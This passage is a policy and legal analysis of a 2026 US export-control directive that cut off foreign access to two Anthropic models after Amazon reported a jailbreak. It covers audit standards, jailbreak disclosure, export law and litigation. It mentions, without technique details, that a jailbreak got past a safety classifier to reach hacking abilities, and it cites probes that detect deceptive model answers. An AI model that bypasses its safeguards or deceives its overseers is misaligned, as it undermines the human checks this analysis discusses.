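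They accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that a capability is present, which covers much of the June dispute. One well-documented success would have shown that Amazon's technique could reach Mythos-level hacking. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed nothing dangerous was harder to prove, because failed attempts can make that more likely but can't establish it. An official who demands proof that no dangerous bypass exists is therefore asking for something no developer can supply by testing.

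Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Even at those rates, probes would produce many false alarms if deception is rare. If 100 responses in 100,000 were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which outside checkers seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

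### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Since no check is complete, it would help if checkers stated how much assurance theirs provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

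The levels grade audits of whole companies, so they would need some adapting to fit a single jailbreak report, but the idea still applies well. Katie Moussouris checked Amazon's report by reading a document the developer had given her. It would have been a much stronger check if CAISI had rerun the prompts with the old classifier in place. In June, officials and Anthropic each cited expert support without saying which kind they had.

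Two of the proposal's other rules would have mattered in June. The first is that auditors should give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting it dictate the conclusion. The second is that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change, since a result can become misleading within days or weeks. Under that rule, Amazon's finding would have lapsed, or at least needed a new test, once Anthropic deployed the new classifier.

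Independence is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues say developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Several of them work at organisations that already evaluate models and would presumably get some of this business, though that doesn't make the rules less sensible.

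The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified assessments. These centers have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court. Such a center could look like a poor judge of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, even if it could fairly judge one between two companies. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers. Rasser wants a new statutory agency to accredit the evaluators.

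### Publishing a bypass or keeping it secret

Anyone can copy a working jailbreak if a checker publishes it, but if the checker withholds it, the developer can't rebut the finding and other experts can't correct it.

A partial answer from software security is to tell the maker about a flaw first and publish after a fix. This suits hosted models fairly well, because the provider can block a technique for every user at once. There is then less reason for secrecy, though a variation may still work, or the same technique may work on another company's model. The approach hardly works for published weights, since nobody can patch the downloaded copies.

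Test questions should often be confidential, since a developer that knows them can tune a model to pass. Exact prompts should often be confidential too, at least until the problem they expose is fixed. Success rates, test dates, safeguard settings and the names of comparison models give an attacker very little, but they are most of what a critic needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, with full reports for company boards and in some cases regulators, and redacted reports for everyone else.

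Keeping a finding secret from the developer is the hardest kind of secrecy to defend. The developer already has the model, and it can't fix a flaw that nobody will describe. Officials may need to protect an intelligence source, for example if they learned of a bypass by watching a foreign group use it. Even then, they can usually describe the technique without revealing how they learned of it. In June, a description of the technique soon appeared on a public blog despite the secrecy.

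### Will people keep reporting flaws?

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the White House, as good practice requires, and within days the government had forced the product offline. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to limit how closely partners can examine their products. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed, but thinks a shutdown would be excessive, may decide not to tell officials about it. A rival, however, now has a reason to report flaws, because a warning to the right official might take a competitor's product off the market. Rasser complains that outcomes depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

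There is little evidence yet that the order has made companies less willing to give governments access to their models. Anthropic promised the government more early access after the order, and OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic made its promise while trying to get its models back, so the promise is a poor guide to what companies would do freely. There would also be no record of reports that researchers decided not to make.

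Independent researchers also face legal risk. Many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a developer can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In the United States, a company might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether the policy covers jailbreaks.

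A safe harbor is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that people who follow certain rules will not face such consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, if auditors follow established practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap. For instance, if an auditor were immune even after careless work, people harmed by a model it had wrongly cleared might have nobody to sue.

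Safe harbors would most help people working alone, who can't afford a lawyer to read the terms of use. They would have made little difference to Amazon's researchers, who had one of the world's largest companies behind them. They also wouldn't reassure developers, whose main fear after June is a government order. To reassure developers, officials would have to make commitments too, such as sharing a reported flaw with the developer and allowing time for a repair unless the danger is immediate.

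## Did export control law allow the June directive?

Officials had made no such commitments in June, so the main limit on them was the law they used. Export control law gave Commerce a good basis for stopping foreigners from handling the models' weights, a much weaker basis for cutting off users abroad, and almost none for stopping foreigners in the United States from sending prompts. The order covered all three groups, so it probably went further than the law allowed.

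Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS normally publishes changes to these rules, often with a chance for the public to comment. With an is-informed letter, it can impose a license requirement on one company immediately and in private. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes. But the two provisions Lutnick cited authorize them only for exports, reexports and transfers, and a letter can't change what counts as an export.

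### Emerging technology

One of the two provisions, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and deals with emerging and foundational technologies. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), published a month after ECRA became law, describes a regular process in which several agencies identify technologies essential to national security and BIS adds them to its controls.

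The law, which FindLaw reproduces, puts the President in charge of that process and requires public notice and comment. The agencies must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. Commerce then controls the technology they identify. It may use interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required."

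That example makes Lutnick's use of a letter easy to defend, but it is harder to show that anyone had first identified the models as an emerging technology. No public account of the order describes such a step, and Kessler told a House committee that the order had needed no interagency review. In the June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members had already asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it.

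Commerce could reply that an interim control would be useless if officials had to collect public comments before using it. That is a persuasive argument for skipping the comment period, but a less persuasive one for skipping the identification, because Congress tied interim controls to technology that the agencies have identified.

Congress also told Commerce to consider restricted countries and likely users when it sets the level of control. Lutnick's requirement covered "any destination worldwide", as quoted by News Times, so it applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Chinese military unit.

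### Military intelligence

Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a license for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve foreign military intelligence. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. It applies to the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A separate section covers other government spy agencies.

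This provision suits the government better than the first. It requires no interagency process, which may be what Kessler had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS public facts to support a finding of risk.

The directive's main legal problem is its worldwide scope. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The best argument for the worldwide scope is that spies can hide their nationality. A GRU officer can open an account in Germany under a false name, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so a rule limited to Russia might not have stopped him. The provision also covers military-intelligence users "wherever located", so BIS can act against a Russian unit working from a third country.

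But BIS may use section 744.22(b) only for "specific" exports, and only because of the risk of military-intelligence use. A directive covering every export of a product to every foreigner is not specific in any ordinary sense. A letter covering the listed countries, plus customers elsewhere whose identity Anthropic had not verified, would have dealt with most of the GRU problem and fitted the section's wording much better.

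BIS reviews license applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for items that may well end up with the GRU. But under the June letter, a British hospital or a Canadian software company would face the same presumption, so Lutnick's invitation to apply for licenses was of little use.

The order was a bit narrower than the phrase "foreign national" suggests. According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR's term is "foreign person", which excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes companies and other bodies incorporated abroad.

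### Weights, the running model and its answers

The EAR covers physical goods, software and "technology". According to Mayer Brown, ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using a product, while the EAR's definition uses "required" instead. The rules generally don't cover information that doesn't meet the definition. Lutnick's letter did not identify any product for which the two models were necessary or required, so it is unclear how he thought they met the definition.

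The answer depends on which part of an AI system officials are trying to control. Rozenshtein thinks export control law fits the model's weights best, because they are the technology itself.

BIS had treated weights as technology before. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created control-list entry 4E091 for certain model weights. The E is the list's code for technology. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that in May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials to disregard the rule and promised to rescind it formally.

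A provision on AI model weights was still in the regulations on August 17, 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), although several commentators had written in June as if the AI Diffusion Rule were already gone. BIS removed the entry for weights only in November. The entry's status probably made little difference to the June letter, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the EAR, including items without their own entry on the control list, which fall into a catch-all category called EAR99. Commerce could therefore have required a license to send the weights abroad even if the AI Diffusion Rule had never existed.

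The running model is harder to classify because users of Fable 5 never receive the weights. The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

A third possibility is that a model's answers are controlled technology, since they are information that users receive. Whether an answer counts depends on its content. A soup recipe does not, but instructions for making a controlled radar component might.

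### Does a prompt export anything?

Suppose that the models are technology. Commerce still has to show that letting a foreigner use one is an export.

For a user abroad, an export is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model's answer leaves the country, but its weights may not.

Export control law treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A release happens when the person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange.

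The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Even seeing a machine briefly does not necessarily reveal how it works. BIS took the same view of encryption, so under its current regulations the ability to access properly encrypted technology does not count as a release or export.

The rules on object code also weaken Commerce's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. A Fable 5 user gets less than someone who receives object code, because the user never has a copy of the program, so it would be odd to count the user's access as a deemed export. This argument is weaker for users abroad, since sending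 object code out of the country is still an export.

BIS has shown that it can write rules about online availability. For example, it treats putting certain encryption software on a website where people abroad can download it as an export, unless the owner takes adequate precautions. But even that rule concerns software that people can copy to their own computers.

BIS had also answered companies' questions about cloud services. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power over the cloud fell outside the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarizes BIS's position that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting anything, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Most users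 of Fable 5 fit that description. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued another opinion in 2011, that industry relies widely on all three, and that they were still on BIS's website when the June letter went out.

These opinions don't settle the matter, because an agency can change how it interprets its rules. They also concerned rented computing power and ordinary software, and BIS issued them years before any model could write exploits on request. But a company that followed them had no warning that BIS had changed its interpretation, and as far as published accounts show, Lutnick's letter did not explain the change.

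### One engineer, two tasks

A Canadian engineer working in California on a temporary visa might paste a payment form's code into Fable 5 and ask it to find the bug. She is a foreign person, so releasing technology to her would be a deemed export to Canada. But she would see only the corrected form, which is unlikely to be controlled, and would learn nothing about Fable 5's weights, architecture or source code. The June letter required Anthropic to get a license before answering her, even though the answer would not be an export under the EAR's own definitions.

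If she asked a different question and the model gave her controlled instructions for producing a missile part, the answer itself could be a deemed export. Whether that export needed a license would normally depend on her nationality, and many transfers to Canadians don't need one.

Suppose she works for Anthropic, and her task is to copy Fable 5's weights to a test server and adjust them. This is probably a release because she has access to the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to weights probably counts as one. Commerce could require a license. Anthropic might argue that a file of billions of numbers reveals no more to a human reader than object code does, but BIS listed weights as technology in 2025, which weakens that argument. If she had permission to open the file but never did, there would be no release, because she would have only potential access.

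The legal basis for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights might keep away the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

The order also created work for customers. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company might have to control indirect use as well as logins. For example, a foreign employee who never opens Claude may use an internal sales tool that automatically sends requests to it.

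### Two replies for the government

Commerce could first reply that access to the model gradually gives away the technology behind it if a rival can copy the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reverse-engineer object code into something like source code, with great effort, yet the EAR doesn't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so the argument could support a limit on suspicious bulk use, but it hardly explains why one question from our engineer needs a license.

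The second reply is stronger because it relies on the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone conduct a cyberattack could be controlled technology, since the EAR covers information needed to develop or use controlled equipment and software. The user clearly receives the answer, so Commerce would not need to show that the user had received the model.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that a missile schematic is equally dangerous whether it comes from a leaked document or a chat window. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought likely to fall under the State Department's separate controls on defense technology. The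 institute did not build anything to check whether the instructions worked, and it did not test for information controlled under the EAR.

According to Just Security, the company that runs the model is the exporter of such answers because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. The company could face civil liability even if a user got the answer through a jailbreak. On this theory, a finding like Amazon's matters legally because it shows that the safeguards may fail to stop an illegal export.

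But this theory supports controlling certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. His letter did not say which answers worried him or which controlled items they related to. Harvard Law Review adds that users have at most potential access to answers nobody has requested yet, and BIS has said that potential access isn't a release. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were so poor that only a complete cutoff could keep controlled answers from getting out. Rozenshtein observes that this is the factual claim the two sides disagreed about. The published evidence doesn't support it.

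### Were the models already public?

The EAR doesn't apply to unclassified software or technology that its owner has published, meaning that anyone can get it and share it freely. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion.

The argument that Anthropic had published the technology looks weak. The public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain it or pass it on, and Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's best one, that users learn nothing about the model's technology by using it. If that is true, Anthropic can't have published the technology by letting people use the model. Anthropic could still make both arguments, relying on publication only if it lost the other.

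Whether the EAR covers individual answers is less clear. Many repeat information already on the internet, which stays outside the EAR when a model repeats it. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Just Security argues that writing such an answer for one person is not publication.

The exclusion affects open models much more. Once a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, the weights generally count as published and the EAR no longer covers them. Export law can therefore restrict models kept on a provider's own servers more easily than open models, whose spread no one can control.

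### Remote access in Congress and at BIS

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The bill was still pending on June 30. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to control remote access. Rozenshtein likewise links the House vote to the fact that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software online.

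The bill is evidence of what people in the field believed, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant in 2018. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. Even if the Senate passed the bill, Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access to chips in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't freely buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in other countries' data centers. The agency said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to bring protections on remote access closer to its controls on physical shipments.

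The rule controls the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of chip power), added up across a data center or several linked ones.

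If BIS believed that remote use was itself an export, it could have required a license for the rental. It attached the requirement to the chips instead, which suggests that it doubted its power over remote use alone, or at least preferred not to depend on it. A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register took a similar approach, under which buyers of certain chips were expected to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

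Another explanation is that many of the data centers are abroad and belong to foreign companies, which BIS can pressure most easily by controlling the supply of chips. One provision of the rule also comes close to regulating the service. Data centers already supplying significant computing power to the listed customers must get a license within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

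The most accurate reading seems to be Wiley's, that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without fully overturning it. BIS had an obvious opportunity in November to adopt the June letter's theory as a general rule, but did not. The November rule would not have helped Lutnick in June either, because Fable 5's users received no chips.

The same document finally removed the old controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

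### Other powers the government could have used

Commerce had alternatives to the June letter, each with its own difficulties:

| Route | What it could reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A published control on frontier models | Every developer whose model meets stated technical criteria | Using a hosted model may still not be an export |
| Rules on what Americans do for foreign military intelligence | Help to those organizations, even without an export | Would not reach ordinary foreign users |
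| Treasury sanctions under emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign targets, including some cloud services | An exception for informational materials |
| Executive Order 13873, on information technology | Threats from foreign adversaries | Its authors designed it for imports, and officials must decide who the adversaries are |

A published control would have been the fairest option for the industry. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that need control before it decides their permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to tell all developers which technical thresholds concern the government. Other companies could then check their own models against those thresholds, which they could not do from a private letter to Anthropic.

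The November chip rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards, so speed is a poor reason to reject this route. Drafting criteria for frontier models would take longer than writing a letter, so it might be best to send a short letter first and publish a rule later. But publishing a rule would not by itself settle whether prompting a model exports anything.

The rules on US persons' activities would address Lutnick's stated concern better than the letter did. ECRA directs the President to control US persons' activities connected to foreign military intelligence services, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it wrote rules for this purpose. Because these rules restrict the help a US person gives, the government would not have to prove that Anthropic had exported a model. But the rules would cover only help to military intelligence services,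 and Anthropic would still have to find out which of its users worked for them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict many foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. It is broader than the EAR in some ways, since it covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for the June directive than the EAR, partly because the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

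IEEPA also has a limit, the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using the act to control "informational materials". A customer that sued over the June order argues that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials. That argument is open to doubt because the Treasury's version of the exception covers materials that already exist, while Fable 5 generates its answers on request. The model itself already exists, but users never receive it.

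The Berman Amendment applies to only one of the two authorities Lutnick used for the June order, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that the EAR lacks. In section 4817, Congress barred Commerce from controlling the export of any technology "described in section 1702(b)" of the same title, which contains the Berman Amendment. If a court found that Fable 5 was informational material, Lutnick would lose that authority. He could still rely on section 744.22(b), which has no such exclusion in its own text.

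### How much evidence does the law require?

Section 744.22(b) requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk, but it sets no standard of proof and doesn't define "unacceptable". BIS doesn't have to show that a spy has obtained the item, that the company did anything wrong, or that a technical test supports its view. The section also doesn't require BIS to show the company its evidence. Officials could have relied on the section even if they had never heard about Amazon's jailbreak.

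However, the section requires a specific kind of risk, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is relevant only if it makes the model more useful to foreign military intelligence. The four House members asked Lutnick what factual basis he had for finding such a risk.

Section 4817 is more demanding because it requires the agencies, when they identify an emerging technology, to consider its development abroad and whether American controls would limit its spread. Anthropic's comparison with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 would matter a great deal in that process. The EAR's foreign availability provisions also allow BIS to relax a control when comparable items are available abroad.

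*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide what to control. An incremental-risk approach bases controls on capability gain. A capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Section 4817 leans towards the incremental-risk approach, while section 744.22(b) lets BIS use either.

Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. He also points out that this approach is easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so it could justify a letter to nearly any developer.

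The government never published a standard connecting test results to restrictions. As Lutnick began to lift the controls, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, according to his second letter, quoted by Axios. The House members had asked what criteria Commerce would use to end the restrictions and who would decide.

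## How can a restriction be challenged in court?

Commerce never published such criteria, so a company that objected to the June directive could not show that officials had broken their own standard. It could still sue, as Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, did on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no judge ruled on whether they were lawful. If the case had continued, Legion would have faced a statute that blocks most of the usual ways to sue a federal agency.

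### Legion's case

Legion, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and named Lutnick among the defendants, according to *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. The directive directly covered some of Legion's developers because they are Canadians who work from Canada.

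In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the directive during the case. Judges grant one only if the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, meaning losses that winning the case later couldn't repair. Legion argued that a company in such a fast-moving field never catches up once it falls behind.

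MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's main legal arguments, which were that the directive went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allow. The APA is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Lutnick didn't invoke IEEPA in his letter, but the part of the EAR he used cites it as a source of authority, so Legion had reason to address it. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that every frontier model can review code for flaws.

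Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to Legion, so Legion also had to establish standing by showing that the government caused its loss and that a court could remedy it. The government could have argued that the letter left Americans free to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. Legion anticipated this argument in its complaint, saying that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". Recent law helps a plaintiff in this position. May (2026) writes in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* that the Supreme Court's decision in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* made it easier for businesses to challenge the regulation of others. In that case, the Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound carmakers.

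Anthropic stayed out of the suit and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration". It was negotiating to get its models back, and a lawsuit might have slowed the talks. A customer like Legion has less to fear from officials, but it also has less evidence. Anthropic could have testified about what officials told it on June 12, while Legion presumably had to rely on public statements and press reports.

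Foreign users had even less chance of a hearing. The Next Web reports that the directive cut off UK AISI's access while it was evaluating the models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a British laboratory could hardly have made the constitutional arguments available to an American one.

### How the case ended

Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

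Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff anything useful. By July 1 no directive remained for a court to set aside. Legion couldn't have sued under the APA for its lost business either, because that act doesn't allow money damages.

The government can't always end a case by withdrawing the measure, though. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Lutnick's express statement that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions would have helped Legion. Courts also make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur. Eighteen days is too short, but Legion would have had to show that it could expect similar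 treatment again.

So Legion might have kept its case alive. But it had its product back, and would have been paying lawyers to establish a principle.

Other export cases have taken a similar course. In 2019 Huawei dropped a suit in the same Washington court after the government returned equipment it had held and said that no license had been necessary. CDRinfo reports that Huawei complained it never got an explanation. In a long dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files' export (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D. Tex. 2023). This can happen without bad faith. In June officials lifted the controls because they were satisfied with Anthropic's repair, but that still left their legal theory untested.

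### Why ordinary review is not available

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself. The agency normally has to hand over the record it acted on. Such a review would have been a good way to test a letter that gave no facts.

ECRA exempts functions exercised under it from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). Legion's APA claim would therefore probably have failed. Legion could have tried to avoid the exemption by arguing that answering a prompt is not an export, so Commerce was not exercising a function under ECRA. A court might have found that argument circular, since the court would have to decide whether the directive was lawful to decide whether it could review the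 directive.

The exemption frees officials from the APA's procedures but not from ECRA's, so officials must still identify an emerging technology before controlling it. The exemption also does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can still request government documents, although ECRA separately protects much of the information in license files.

According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on government procedure, addressed the subject in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). Congress still included an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018.

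Elsewhere, Donohue (2026) finds that the APA now applies to a growing number of security decisions and that judges defer less than they used to. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees this as a particular problem for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's judicial review provisions, and ECRA exempts actions taken under it from those provisions. A challenger could still use the decision's reasoning, but could not simply demand that a court apply it.

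### Claims that the agency exceeded its powers

Despite the exemption, a plaintiff can still bring two kinds of claim: that the agency violated the Constitution, or that it acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

*Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* shows how hard an ultra vires claim is to win. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce cited alleged forced labor when it put the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. According to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the company sued under ECRA, the APA and the Due Process Clause. It sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that ECRA doesn't let Commerce list companies for human rights abuses.

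The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, refused. In the court's opinion, Judge Katsas (2022) set out three things that a plaintiff must establish:

1. Congress has not expressly barred this kind of review.
2. The plaintiff has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Changji failed on the third part of the test. In its brief, summarized by MLex (2022), the government argued that "Congress nowhere prohibited" such listings. Midpage notes that ECRA includes human rights among its foreign policy aims and gives Commerce a residual power to take any action needed to carry out the act. Under this test, a gap in the statute usually favors the agency.

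That month, the same court rejected a similar claim from FedEx, which objected that Commerce held carriers liable for illegal exports even if they didn't know what was in the package. The court, in an opinion by Judge Millett (2022), again required far more than an ordinary legal mistake. The Supreme Court was similarly strict in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, and compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, the long throw that a losing football team tries in the last seconds.

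Legion's position was a little better than Changji's. Nobody doubted that sending goods to Changji's mill would be an export, so the only dispute was over Commerce's reason for stopping it. Legion argued that there was no export at all, and ECRA gives Commerce power only over exports. A court would surely have stopped Commerce from requiring a license for something that clearly wasn't an export. But answering a foreigner's prompt is close enough to an export for competent lawyers to disagree about it, and serious disagreement is almost enough to defeat a claim that an agency *plainly* exceeded its powers.

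A challenger must also identify a specific prohibition that the directive violates. The closest is ECRA's bar on controlling "informational materials", but it may not cover a hosted model, and it limits only one of Lutnick's two authorities. A challenge could therefore fail even if the directive is unlawful on the better reading of the rules.

Plaintiffs sometimes try to avoid the test by presenting a statutory violation as a constitutional one, since an official who acts without authority from Congress arguably violates the separation of powers. That has become harder in the D.C. Circuit, where two panels in 2025 relied on the 1994 case *Dalton v. Specter* to reject challenges to the Trump administration. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, both panels read *Dalton* as a broad limit on judicial review.

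### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. Press accounts of Legion's complaint don't mention the doctrine, but it would have suited the case.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump imposed under IEEPA. May treats the decision as an application of the major questions doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

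Legion could have invoked the major questions doctrine, arguing that Commerce was claiming the power to switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people under a 2018 statute that nobody had read that way for eight years. It could also have argued that BIS lacked authority over remote access, since the House had passed a bill to grant it. The government would have replied that the directive concerned two models from one company, and that Congress deliberately gave the executive broad discretion over sensitive technology. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, where judges traditionally defer to the President.

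The major questions doctrine also conflicts with the *Changji* ultra vires test, because an unclear statute counts against the agency under the doctrine but in its favor under the test. A challenger to an export control needs a court to apply the doctrine even though Congress has ruled out APA review. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a court may do that, and the answer would probably decide a case like Legion's.

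### Notice, evidence and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving a person of property without due process of law. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a due process challenge remains available when a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act does not.

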